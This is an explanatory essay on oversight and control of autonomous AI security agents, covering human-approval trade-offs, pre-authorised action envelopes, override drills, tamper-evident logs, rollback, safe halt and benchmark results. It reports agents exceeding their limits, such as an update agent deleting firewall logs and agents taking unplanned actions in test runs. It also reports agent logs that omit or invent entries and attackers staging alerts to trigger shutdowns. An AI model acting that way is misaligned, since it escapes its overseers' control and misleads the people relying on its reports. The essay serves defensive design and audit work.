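Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to handle a situation they had little practice with because of automation.

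This is a good objection to acting first while pretending that the analyst on duty is in charge, and it applies equally to approval that exists only on paper. If the analyst had clicked "approve" after ten seconds, with forty more requests waiting, the company could point to a signature, but the decision would be no better. Ben Green makes this case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), based on a survey of 41 such policies. He concludes that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies expect, and that the policies make it easier to justify using faulty algorithms. He argues that agencies should show evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it.

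The Cipher Brief's *the limits of human oversight at machine speed*, an opinion essay from May 2026, uses a similar point to argue for faster action. Reviewers can verify the machine's reasoning only by redoing its work, and then the machine saves no time. In the essay's clearest example, which doesn't involve AI, Microsoft had engineers in China maintain US government cloud systems and hired Americans as "digital escorts" to enter the changes. The escorts often did not understand what they were entering. According to the essay, review in such cases delays the work without making it safer.

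The dilemma is a little too simple. A reviewer can catch an obvious error without redoing all the work, as the essay acknowledges, and a quick look may be enough to notice that the agent is about to shut down the wrong building's network. The essay's practical advice is better, which is either to give reviewers few enough decisions that they can really check them or to admit that the machine decides. In the second case, more responsibility moves to the people who built the system and those who set its authority. For the online shop, questions should then go first to whoever allowed the agent to shut it down without asking.

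### A rule for weighing delay against error

Whether to wait depends on a few quantities that can be put into a simple rule. The rule and its numbers are only an illustration and do not come from any real company. Let

- p be the chance that the alert is genuine,
- d the damage per minute of delay,
- T the minutes until a person decides,
- c the cost of a wrong action, and
- r the share of wrong actions that a reviewer would stop.

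If the agent acts first, the company loses c whenever the alert is false. If the agent asks first, the company suffers T minutes of damage whenever the alert is genuine, and still loses c when the reviewer fails to stop a wrong action. The expected losses are:

Acting first: (1 − p) × c

Asking first: p × d × T + (1 − p) × (1 − r) × c

Acting first is better when its expected loss is smaller, which simplifies to

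p × d × T > r × (1 − p) × c

The left side is the expected cost of waiting, and the right side is the expected loss that the review prevents.

Suppose that p = 0.8, d = $2,000 and T = 15, so waiting costs 0.8 × $2,000 × 15 = $24,000. Suppose also that wrongly isolating a laptop costs $50,000 and wrongly isolating a production server, which customers or staff depend on, costs $400,000. The laptop figure is high, though it might suit a trader's machine, and a lower one would strengthen the case for acting first. The table compares a perfect reviewer with one who stops half of the wrong actions.

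| | Laptop, r = 1 | Laptop, r = 0.5 | Server, r = 1 | Server, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of waiting | $24,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Expected loss that review prevents | $10,000 | $5,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Better choice | Act first | Act first | Ask first | Ask first |
| Decision time above which acting first is better | 6.25 minutes | About 3 minutes | 50 minutes | 25 minutes |

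The worse reviewer does not change either choice, but the advantage of asking first about the server shrinks from $56,000 to $16,000. It disappears when r, the share of wrong shutdowns the reviewer stops, falls to 0.3. Below that, a 15-minute wait for review costs more than it saves, even for the server. The argument about rubber stamps therefore depends on r, which experiments can measure. A later section looks at how well reviewers do.

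How long a person takes to decide matters just as much. If nobody could decide for 19 hours, as at the Dutch institute, waiting would cost $1.8 million on these numbers, so the agent should act first even on the server. The real cost would surely be lower, because damage stops growing once the attacker has taken everything, but it would probably still exceed $80,000.

A company can also change the numbers. A night shift lowers T, and a quick way to restore a server lowers c. Microsoft's report, as Coker quotes it, identifies "too much standing access, too loosely enforced" as a core failure that long predates AI. Removing access that people and programs do not need lowers d, because an intruder can do less in each minute. This makes it safer for the agent to ask first, and it is useful even if the agent never acts.

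### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that reviewers never reject a correct action. If they reject 5% of correct actions, and each rejection lets an attack continue and do $1 million of damage, asking first costs another 0.8 × 0.05 × $1 million = $40,000, for a total of $64,000. Review is still worthwhile for the server if the reviewer catches every wrong action, because it then prevents $80,000 of losses. If the reviewer catches only half of them (r = 0.5), review prevents $40,000, and the agent should act first.

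It also treats each alert separately, although errors often come together. If one faulty detection rule wrongly flags 20 servers, acting first costs 20 × $400,000 = $8 million in a single morning, and possibly more because the servers that would normally take over are down too. A reviewer who sees the requests one after another will probably become suspicious by the third or fourth, so review is worth more against such a run of errors than against 20 unrelated ones. The reviewer may lose this advantage if the agent sends all 20 as a single request.

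The rule's most serious omission is that an attacker can change its inputs on purpose. With a perfect reviewer and a 15-minute wait, the agent should shut down the server without asking once p rises above about 0.93. An attacker who learns that threshold knows how convincing a fake infection has to be. The attacker can also flood the analysts with false alarms until a decision takes an hour instead of 15 minutes. At p = 0.8, the expected cost of waiting then rises from $24,000 to $96,000, and a company that followed the rule would let the agent act first on the server, so one more staged alert would be enough to make the agent shut it down.

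## Limits set in advance: which actions need no approval

The rule for weighing delay against error requires new estimates for every alert, and an attacker can distort them while the alert is open. An organisation can partly avoid these problems by listing in advance the only actions the agent may take without approval. A staged infection may still fool the agent, but it cannot by itself trigger an action that needs a person's approval.

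### Benefit and regret

*High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018), from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), proposes a simple way to decide which actions need no approval. It sorts responses by benefit, which is high when the threat is confirmed or well understood, and regret, which is high when the response could disrupt the organisation's work.

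| | Low regret | High regret |
|---|---|---|
| High benefit | Remove known malware. Organisations already automate this. | Patch a vulnerable system that the organisation depends on. People should oversee it, and how closely depends on the risk the organisation accepts. |
| Low benefit | Block a suspect address that nobody in the organisation has ever contacted. This is the best place to add automation. | Shut down the mail server because of one odd login. Investigate first, and do not automate. |

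The mail server is only an illustration, because APL gives no example for that quadrant.

The laboratory wants organisations to ask when to automate an action instead of whether to. Watson and Hancock (2018), in *Low-Regret Response Actions*, make the same point about which action to automate. The quadrant for blocking an address, for instance, depends on how the company uses that address. Blocking it is low-regret if no computer in the company has ever connected to it, and high-regret if the payroll system connects to it every night.

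Frick (2021), in *Applying "Low-Regret" Methodology for Response to Indicators*, calls a response low-regret if it is "extremely unlikely to disrupt operations" even when the warning behind it is mistaken. The rule from the previous section shows why an agent can take such a response without approval. If a wrong block costs $100, only one warning in ten is genuine, and damage and waiting time are as before, then waiting costs 0.1 × $2,000 × 15 = $3,000. Even a perfect reviewer would save only 0.9 × $100 = $90, so the agent should act first even though it is usually wrong.

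In Frick's pilot work, up to 99% of the incoming warnings that were not false positives concerned something nobody in the organisation had used. Analysts reviewed how the automated process performed instead of approving each block. The 99% figure does not measure how many of the resulting blocks later caused trouble. A company might sign a contract next week with a supplier whose address the agent blocked today. Frick therefore recommends making blocks easy for staff to undo.

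APL also counts locking an account after repeated failed logins as high-benefit and low-regret. That no longer holds if someone enters wrong passwords on purpose to lock out staff.

A bigger weakness is that the matrix helps most where the decision is already easy. For actions with high benefit and high regret, APL recommends oversight and says that preventing the attack is usually better than responding to it. This advice is good but doesn't help a company that finds ransomware on a production server at night. Watson and Hancock suggest regularly asking analysts which missing fact would have shown that an action was low-regret, then checking whether the company already has that fact. For example, if the company restarts a server every Sunday at 3 a.m., isolating it at that hour may cause little disruption.

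People may also disagree about where an action belongs. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted the tools that AI agents use into five classes of reversibility. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools with an AI assistant's help, 75 ratings matched the draft labels and 67 were stricter. He was not an independent judge, and some of the AI's suggestions were wrong. Even so, a company would be unwise to let one person sort its actions.

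### An envelope borrowed from self-driving cars

CSET's *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, a one-page summary of the 2023 report by Lohn and colleagues, recommended working out thresholds for authorising autonomous defence agents. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, propose a detailed scheme for doing so. They start from the "operational design domain" of a self-driving car, which is the set of conditions in which the car may drive itself, such as motorways in dry weather. Their version for security agents is an envelope of authorised actions with four dimensions:

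ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P

A stands for kinds of assets, T for time periods, D for data sensitivity levels and P for responses. Each combination of the four is either inside the envelope or outside it. Kang and colleagues give this sample envelope for a company.

| Dimension | Inside the envelope | Outside the envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Computers not used in production; test accounts | Production accounts and permissions; services that customers use |
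| Times | Supervised normal operation; approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migration, deployment and change freezes |
| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data; trade secrets |
| Responses | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one computer | Cancel every login in the organisation; change policy across several organisations |

An agent needs two people's approval to act on an asset in the right-hand column. If its information about planned changes is missing or out of date, it must go back to proposing actions and waiting for approval.

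The formula is more flexible than the table because the company can authorise each combination of conditions and response separately. Four kinds of asset, three periods, three data levels and six responses give 4 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 216 combinations. For example, the company could let the agent isolate a production server only during a quiet period. A table that treats each dimension on its own row cannot include that exception.

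Kang and colleagues also allow temporary exceptions. For example, a severe ransomware warning and fresh proof that the system's software is unaltered may together let the agent isolate a production computer that is normally off limits. Their formal definition does not quite match this example, because it covers only combinations already inside the envelope. The exception is reasonable because speed matters most when ransomware is on a production computer, but a staged infection might also trigger it.

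Limits set in advance constrain an agent only if other software enforces them. In *PocketAgents* (2026), the language model investigates and submits a structured report, and separate software decides whether to accept it. In 18 trials, this software accepted 13 block requests and rejected four reports for their format. In the remaining trial, the agent made a valid decision to take no action. These checks kept malformed requests from reaching the network, but a well-formed request to block the wrong address could still pass.

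### Four control states

In SecODD, an agent is always in one of four states. Three of these states correspond to tiers, which determine how many safeguards the organisation must have.

| State | What the agent may do | Example | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0, advisory | Propose an action and wait for a person | A playbook awaiting an analyst's sign-off | T1 |
| s1, reversible | Act, if people can roll the action back within a set time | Isolating one computer for a few minutes | T2 |
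| s2, high-impact | Carry out a pre-authorised action, which a person must review afterwards | Freezing the account that a critical program runs under | T3 |
| s3, halt | Almost nothing; the agent is suspended | An operator stops a misbehaving agent | None |

T3 is less automatic than this suggests. Kang and colleagues define s2 by review after action, but they also require two people to approve any T3 action that affects accounts, customer-facing systems or policy shared between organisations. Two of their three examples of T3 actions need this approval. Labelling an action T3 instead of T2 would therefore often mean that the agent has to wait for two approvals instead of none.

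The Australian Signals Directorate wrote guidance on AI agents with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to prevent them from taking high-impact actions without prior human approval. Under the guidance, the designers or operators decide when an agent needs approval, never the agent itself. The guidance does not specify whether approving a class of actions months earlier counts as prior approval.

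### The chance that somebody can step in

Kang and colleagues want to measure human oversight instead of assuming it. They define the intervention probability as

P_int is the probability that a qualified person can override the agent within the time τ_O, given its state and the time of day or year.

The organisation chooses τ_O and estimates the probability from records of who acknowledged alerts, whether the override channels worked and who was on call. Real overrides are rare, so most of the evidence has to come from drills. Suppose staff override the agent within a minute in 36 of 40 daytime drills, but in only 8 of 20 at night. The estimates are then 90% by day and 40% by night, but with only 20 night drills, the true night figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. If staff know a drill is coming, the estimates will be too high.

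The choice of τ_O matters as much as the drills. At QNET, Microsoft's software began isolating a computer 14 seconds after selecting that action. A τ_O of five minutes would measure whether somebody could release the computer afterwards, not whether anyone could have prevented the isolation. For an irreversible action, τ_O should be shorter than the delay before the agent acts.

Kang and colleagues' audit passes an agent on human oversight if 95% of overrides happen within the time limit τ_O and, for T3, two people's approval is on record. An auditor should count unanswered alerts as failures, because they have no response time and leaving them out of the calculation would overstate how well the night shift oversees the agent.

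An analyst who has time to intervene may still fail to recognise a mistake. If an analyst can respond in time in 90% of cases but notices only half of the wrong actions, and the two are independent, the analyst will stop about 45% of the wrong actions (0.9 × 0.5). Kang and colleagues partly recognise this when they write that "a dashboard is not oversight" unless a qualified person can both understand the action and override it in time, but their formula measures only the override.

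### A score for accountability

After an incident, Kang and colleagues combine three findings into a score for the organisation that deployed the agent:

L = α × [action outside the envelope] + β × (1 − P_int) + γ × [due-care conditions violated]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. A higher score means the deploying organisation bears more of the accountability. Kang and colleagues intend the score to structure an investigation, not to calculate damages.

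The weights α, β and γ are not fixed, and the choice of weights can change which of two organisations scores worse. Suppose one organisation's agent acts outside its envelope while an analyst is watching, with P_int = 0.9. A second organisation's agent stays inside its envelope at night, when P_int = 0.2. Neither organisation violates a due-care condition. If α and β are both 1, the first organisation scores 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 and the second scores 0.8, so the first looks worse. If α stays at 1 and β is 3, the scores are 1.3 and 2.4, and the second looks worse. Kang and colleagues say that each sector must calibrate the weights with real data, which nobody has yet done.

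A company could also lower its score by declaring an envelope so wide that the agent rarely leaves it. One fault can count twice, since a broken override channel both lowers P_int and violates a due-care condition.

There are seven of these conditions, which together make up what Kang and colleagues call a Mitigation Safe Harbor:

1. The organisation has declared its envelope, with version numbers, and a list of forbidden actions.
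2. People have authorised high-impact actions beforehand and can review them within τ_O.
3. Independent evaluation includes simulated attacks and a trial in shadow mode, where the agent makes recommendations but does not act.
4. A tamper-evident log holds the agent's inputs, software versions, confidence scores, commands and overrides.
5. The organisation installs safety-critical updates by the vendor's deadline.
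6. Staff can override the agent through several channels, and they rehearse overrides and rollbacks on a published schedule.
7. The organisation reports incidents to the competent registry within fixed times.

Despite the name, meeting all seven gives the organisation no legal immunity, only evidence that it took due care. The scheme records the role, authority and duties of the deploying organisation, the vendor and any outside monitoring company, along with the evidence each must keep, so that an investigator can find out who could have prevented a failure.

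Four engineering requirements supply much of the evidence.

| Requirement | What an auditor checks |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident logging | The share of required records available, an unbroken chain and valid timestamps |
| Human intervention | Override times, whether overrides work, and two approvals for T3 actions |
| Rollback | How many rehearsals succeed, and how long they take to reach a safe state |
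| Safe halt | Whether the agent stops through either of two independent channels and loses authority |

In the sample audit, an organisation meets the logging requirement if 95% of the required records are available. An organisation with 38 of 40 records would pass even if the missing two were the command that shut down a server and the confidence score behind it. A short list of records that must always be present would fix this.

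### A file migration that looks like ransomware

Kang and colleagues apply the scheme to an invented case. An agent at T2 sees a program renaming large numbers of files on a critical application server, as ransomware often does. It isolates the server, ends the open sessions and freezes the account that the server's software runs under. But the program is carrying out an approved file migration, and the isolation takes down a service that customers are using.

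The audit finds that the agent was in state s1 and that the declared envelope did not include the migration window. The action therefore fails the envelope check, but it passes the checks on evidence, override time and rollback. Most of the accountability falls on the company, which did not give the agent its change schedule. The supplier also bears some responsibility because it should have tested the agent against this kind of drift, and the infrastructure provider bears some for log delivery.

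The state should be labelled s2, not s1. Kang and colleagues define s2 with the example of freezing such an account on a critical workload, which is what this agent did. The action should therefore count as T3, where the safeguards are stricter. It affected both an account and a customer-facing system, so two people should have approved it, and the scenario mentions no approval. With the right label, the agent would probably fail on human oversight as well, and the company would look considerably worse. The sample envelope also requires two approvals for customer-facing services at any time, so if the company had adopted it, adding the migration window would not have been enough to make the action acceptable.

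Kang and colleagues suggest three remedies. The agent should return to advisory mode when it lacks information about planned changes, require two independent signs of ransomware before it contains anything, and lose its T2 authority after repeated false positives on the same kind of critical asset. The first remedy works if the agent can detect that information is missing. It can detect that nobody has updated the change calendar for a week, but not that somebody left one migration out of a current calendar. The second remedy would help in that case if the signs were independent. Mass renaming and heavy disk activity are not independent, because a migration causes both.

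Requiring approval during migrations also lets an attacker who learns the schedule strike while the agent is waiting. The company can reduce this risk by having an analyst on duty during each migration.

In the second hypothetical case, a clock drifts after maintenance, and staff can no longer log in because their one-time codes depend on the time. The agent mistakes the failed logins for an attack and cancels every login in the organisation. It fails on the envelope, and also on human oversight because it alerts people only after acting. Kang and colleagues would remove the agent's power to cancel every login and have it use milder responses, such as limiting login attempts or asking for further proof of identity.

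The results of both audits follow from the scenarios' assumptions. Nobody has yet run SecODD in a working security operations centre, so the passes illustrate how an audit would proceed but are not evidence of how often real agents would pass. Shadow mode could supply some of the missing data, such as how often an agent would have isolated a healthy server. It could not show how quickly people would stop a real isolation or what would stay broken after a rollback, because the agent does not isolate anything in shadow mode.

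### A log the agent cannot rewrite

An investigator can reconstruct the migration incident only if the log is trustworthy. A common method is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different fingerprint. Each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, writes the rule as

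h_i = SHA-256(h_(i−1) ‖ e_i)

where e_i is the text of entry i, h_i is its fingerprint, ‖ means joining two pieces of text together, and SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. Here is a chain with three entries. The fingerprints are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:14:05, mass renaming on server APP-7, confidence 0.81 | 0000 | 7c1e |
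| 2 | 02:14:20, isolated APP-7 | 7c1e | b95a |
| 3 | 02:14:22, froze APP-7's account | b95a | 3f08 |

Suppose somebody later changes the confidence in entry 1 from 0.81 to 0.99 to make the isolation look more justified. The fingerprint of entry 1 is now, say, 90b3. Entry 2 still contains the original fingerprint, 7c1e, so anyone who checks the chain finds the mismatch.

But anyone who can write to the whole log can recalculate the fingerprints of all three entries, and the altered chain will pass the check. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, therefore lets operators keep a copy of the latest fingerprint in outside storage that accepts additions but no changes. If the outside copy is 3f08 and the log ends in something else, somebody has rewritten the log. Entries newer than the last copy remain unprotected, so the system should make copies often.

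An agent must not have permission to rewrite its own log, because it could damage the log even without trying to conceal anything. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an update agent that receives a request to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The directorate recommends giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. Kang and colleagues recommend a one-way channel for high-impact agents that lets records leave the agent's system but lets no commands back in.

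A hash chain also doesn't reveal that its newest entries are missing. If entry 3 disappears, entries 1 and 2 still link correctly, and the investigator never learns that the agent froze the account. Shaw caused such losses by letting a database confirm each record before it reached the disk. Over five runs, crashes erased the records of seven decisions that the system had already sent out, and every chain still passed the check.

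Shaw's remedy is to store the record before allowing the action. In 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, no decision that the system had sent out was missing from the log. Storing the record first slowed one customer's chain to about 58 decisions a second on the laptop Shaw used, which is probably plenty for isolating computers. A more serious problem for a security agent is that an attacker who fills the log's disk can stop the agent from acting at all. The alternative is to let the action proceed and leave a marker, stored separately, showing that a record is missing. The marker seems the better choice for isolating an employee's laptop, but the agent should probably wait for the record to be stored before freezing a critical account.

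A log can be false even if nobody has changed or deleted an entry since it was written, because the hash chain protects whatever the agent's software wrote. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, made one agent's software omit a reply from its log in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed the check in all 28. They then compared logs with a separate record kept outside the agent's software, which caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 accurate logs. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which a signed log lists three emails but the mail gateway recorded four. A security agent's actions often leave similar records in other systems. The network switch can record disconnecting APP-7 and the login system can record freezing the account, so an investigator can compare these records with the agent's log.

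### Why a rollback needs rehearsal

Kang and colleagues require a rehearsed rollback for every reversible action. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the agent loses its permission to act alone until a new one succeeds. This is strict but sensible, because an obvious undo command may not work. Waghmare and Sufi tested several and found that the documented command for undoing a saved change to a software project did not restore a merge that had been in progress.

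Other rollbacks reversed the agent's action but also erased work that people had done since. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a file from a copy made before an agent's edit, they lost a colleague's later changes. Deleting a database table that an agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before, but it also deleted a row that somebody had added to the table. A company will miss this kind of damage if it tests a rollback on a practice system that nobody else is using. The test should include changes that other people make between the agent's action and the rollback.

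For the frozen account on APP-7, a rehearsal would show whether the software starts again when staff unfreeze the account, in what order they must restart the programs that depend on it, and whether the analyst on duty has permission to unfreeze it. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration: permission to reverse the change, a full record of the earlier state, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

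*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run continuously, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. In the security field, *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) lets the agent take only reversible actions without approval, and makes it write a script for reversing each one, which an analyst can run with a single click. It also tests each containment action in a simulated copy of the network to see whether the action would cut off something essential. It would make sense to test the reversal script there too.

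*SENTINEL-RL* counts ending a user's session as reversible. The user can log in again but may have lost an hour of unsaved work. Similarly, ending a system's isolation does not recover every lost sale. If APP-7 handles 300 orders an hour and is isolated for 40 minutes, customers cannot place about 200 orders. Some will come back later, and others will buy elsewhere. The audit of the migration case gives the company a passing result for recovery without counting such losses.

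When a company cannot undo an action, it may be able to compensate for it, for example by paying a supplier's late fee. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions in advance by whether they can be compensated for fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group, which includes sending an email. For security agents, the same action can move between these groups as time passes. Isolating a payment server for two minutes may only delay some payments, but isolating it past the bank's daily deadline may cause the company to miss payroll. The company can account for this by setting SecODD's limit on rollback time separately for each asset, based on how long the business can manage without that asset.

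### Stopping the agent

If the agent is the problem, undoing its actions one at a time may not work, because it can keep repeating them. SecODD therefore requires a safe halt. A qualified operator must be able to suspend the agent through at least two independent channels, and the halt must reduce the agent's authority. Two channels are necessary because the agent may have cut off one of them. For example, an agent that isolates the server running its control panel also disables the panel's stop button.

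Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026. Formal guidance will later replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC called for an emergency shutdown safeguard, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. The advice followed a government-backed assessment in which AI agents took unplanned actions involving real people or organisations 19 times across 10 test runs.

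Halting a security agent, unlike halting a scheduling assistant, switches off part of the company's defence, so an attacker would want to be able to trigger a halt. The halt command therefore needs strong authentication, and a halted agent should preferably keep watching and sending alerts but take no other action.

Halting the agent also leaves its earlier actions in place. The computers it isolated and the accounts it froze stay that way until somebody reviews them, and an action interrupted halfway may be harder to repair than a finished one. Halt drills should therefore continue until a named person has taken over every open case.

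## Tests of security agents on practice networks

A company that sets limits for an agent has to estimate how often the agent will be wrong. Practice networks provide some of the evidence, because researchers know which activity is an attack, and nobody suffers if an agent shuts down the wrong server.

### Six teams at a NATO exercise

In November 2022, six teams at NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise in Estonia defended the computers and simulated power grid of an imaginary military base while attacking one another. The organisers gave three randomly chosen teams a prototype of the NATO agent. *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023) judged the prototype by the teams' own reports and by total system uptime.

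All six teams kept their grids online, according to Argonne National Laboratory, the US government laboratory that built the prototype. Grid uptime is therefore no evidence of whether the agent helped. Uptime on other services may have differed, but with three teams on each side, even the top three places all going to teams with the agent would be weak evidence. There are 20 ways to pick three teams from six, so that result would occur by chance one time in 20 if the agent had no effect. The six results are also hard to treat as independent, because one team's successful attack was another team's outage. And the teams knew whether they had the agent, which may have influenced their reports.

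The prototype helped its users understand the attacks and advised them on what to do next, so the exercise is poor evidence of how an agent would act alone when human command does not answer. Blakely and colleagues found that both the automated responses and the interaction with operators needed more work.

### Agents trained in a simulator

Most tests involve no people. In the CAGE challenges, a series of public contests, researchers train defending agents by trial and error in a simulator. An agent loses points when a simulated attacker compromises machines, and training favours behaviour that loses the fewest points. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes the first two contests, which used a small company network, and the third, which used a network of drones. The fourth used a larger company network with a team of defending agents.

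Agents did very well in the simulator. The winning entry in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lost an average of 8.09 points or fewer in every setting, where the penalty for a compromised operational server was 10 points per step. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) reports that a language model, without any retraining, matched the strongest trained agent from the second contest.

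Little of this success has reached real networks. CSET called the agents' abilities "rudimentary and incomplete" in 2023. In November 2026, Rice, Park and Kwasinski still knew of no defender trained this way that handles responses on a working network (*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*). One reason is that many of these agents are built for a fixed set of machines, so a company would have to retrain its agent whenever it added a server. Researchers also often test an agent on the same simulated network it trained on.

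Log formats can also prevent an agent from identifying the program behind an attack. Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *ARENA*, presented one invented ransomware attack in three formats. A simple agent detected all five stages in each format. But one format recorded a program and its network connection in separate rows, and with that format the agent could not link two of the stages to the program responsible. It would have raised the right alarm but could not have identified which program to shut down. A second agent, which joined the rows, identified the program every time.

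### Five people against the agents

A Swedish test published in September 2026 came closer to real conditions. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) used 37 virtual machines, an automated attacker and simulated employees who sent email, opened files and set off false alerts. In each two-hour episode, the defender could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network. The score added up penalties for machines the attacker had compromised and machines the defender had disabled.

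The table gives average costs (lower is better) with the simulated employees active. One attacker explored the network widely, and the other took the fastest route to a payroll server.

| Defender | Exploring attacker | Direct attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no response at all) | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Simple rule that acts on every recognised alert | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Trained agent | 14,270 | 13,205 |
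| Agent trained with some false and missing alerts | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| People | 2,875 | 2,956 |

People did far better than any agent against the exploring attacker. Against the direct attacker, people did about as well as taking no action, and every agent did worse. The agents' main problem was overreaction. The better trained agent allowed less damage from the direct attacker than people did (1,655 versus 2,141), but caused about five times as much disruption (4,157 versus 815).

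Only five people took part, two against the exploring attacker and three against the direct one. They watched a single network for two hours, which is easier than a normal night shift. The ranking also depends on how much the organisation values keeping its machines running. Against the direct attacker, Nyberg and colleagues calculate that attack damage would have to cost roughly 30% more before any of the agents was worth using.

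Some faults the researchers found while setting up the test matter as much as the scores. In an early version, isolating a machine also cut off its alerts, so the agent could no longer detect anything on it. The software also assumed that every action had worked, although some commands failed because a queue was full. An agent with this fault could tell command that it had isolated a machine that was still connected. The attack tool was also broken for several rounds, and the researchers credited the defenders for its failures until they compared the results with those of a defender that did nothing.

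### An automated attacker against commercial defences

Companies usually add an agent to their existing security software, which may act on its own. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) tested this combination in May 2026 on an eight-machine network protected by Microsoft Defender XDR. The attacker was NodeZero, a commercial program that breaks into networks to find their weaknesses. Each round had four steps.

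1. The defending agent received the results of the last attack and chose new Defender settings, within a budget that represented the work each change would take.
2. A control program applied the settings and waited for the machines to restart.
3. NodeZero attacked, usually for one to two hours.
4. The control program matched the attacker's records with Defender's and passed the results to the agent for the next round.

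The agent therefore prepared for the next attack and did not respond to one in progress. Prinos and Brush compared agents built on two language models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller security model from Cisco, in four pairs of trials with 20 attacks in total. They measured how much of each attack Defender detected or prevented, and identified which setting or component was responsible for each block.

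The agents chose the same three settings in six of the eight trials. Their rules accounted for only 51 of the 4,758 recorded blocks, about 1%, and Defender's built-in automation accounted for the rest. Between the first attack and the last, the share of attack events that Defender prevented rose in three trials, fell in three and did not change in two. These results do not show that either agent improved the defence or that one model was better than the other. Prinos and Brush present the trials as a demonstration of the method and draw three lessons from them.

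First, Defender's logs suit analysts better than experimenters. For some rules, they record only one event per process per hour, so the count of 51 may be too low. A rule against password theft fired 55 times, mostly on harmless Windows processes. Second, counting all blocks would credit the agent with those Defender made. Third, Defender's automation varied from day to day. Two attacks two days apart, both before the agents had changed anything, produced 111 and 991 automatic blocks.

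The second lesson also applies to oversight. If the agent reported only the actions taken under its own rules, command would learn of just 1% of the blocks on the network. After a trial, the control program could release isolated machines, but a person had to unblock user accounts by hand.

Prinos and Brush work for Horizon3.ai, which sells NodeZero and may benefit from evidence that defences need more testing. Their test also covers only one attacker, one security product and one small network.

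### SIR-Bench: telling attacks from false alarms

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, April 2026) tested how well an agent separates genuine attacks from false alarms. The team, at Amazon Web Services, took 129 patterns from past incidents, rebuilt similar cloud systems and replayed the attacks in them. A language model then varied the details, and security engineers checked each variation. Of the benchmark's 794 cases, 475 are genuine attacks and 319 are harmless activity that looks suspicious, such as a storage folder that a company made public on purpose.

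Amazon's agent recognised 97.1% of the genuine attacks, missing 14 of them. It rejected 73.4% of the false alarms and mistook the other 85 for attacks. However, the results for individual categories add up to about 100 such mistakes, which would make the rejection rate 69%. The agent did worst on malicious files, where it rejected only 48% of false alarms, because it relied on cloud logs, which record little of what happens inside a machine.

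Begimher and colleagues estimate from operational data that experienced analysts recognise 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. The analysts did not work on the same cases as the agent, so although the agent's results look competitive, they cannot be compared directly with these figures.

To check the verdict, an analyst would need the facts that engineers expected a good investigation to add to the alert. The agent found 41.9% of these by Amazon's overall count. That is probably too high, because it is also the figure for the best of the four categories. Weighting the categories by their number of cases gives about 34%.

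The benchmark's combined score weights recognising attacks nine times as heavily as rejecting false alarms. Begimher and colleagues argue that a false alarm wastes an analyst's time but "causes no direct security harm". Their argument is reasonable for an agent that only advises. But if the agent isolates a server based on its verdict, a false alarm causes an outage, and the combined score makes the agent look safer than it is.

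### What 97% means when attacks are rare

In SIR-Bench, 60% of the cases are genuine, so about 84% of the agent's positive verdicts are correct (461 of 546). Suppose that an agent with the same error rates receives 10,000 alerts, of which only 1% are genuine, and acts on every positive verdict:

Attacks contained: 100 × 461/475 ≈ 97

Harmless events contained: 9,900 × 85/319 ≈ 2,640

The agent now makes about 27 wrong containments for every right one, although it recognises attacks just as well as before. The table shows the same calculation for other shares of genuine alerts.

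| Genuine alerts | Attacks contained | Harmless events contained | Containments that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,850 | 1,330 | 78% |
| 10% | 970 | 2,400 | 29% |
| 1% | 97 | 2,640 | 3.5% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 2,660 | 0.04% |

The last row is plausible. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of a security operations centre that received at least 24,000 alerts a day, 0.01% of them from true attacks. Even if 1% of alerts came from true attacks, the agent would have to reject about 99% of false alarms for half of its containments to be correct.

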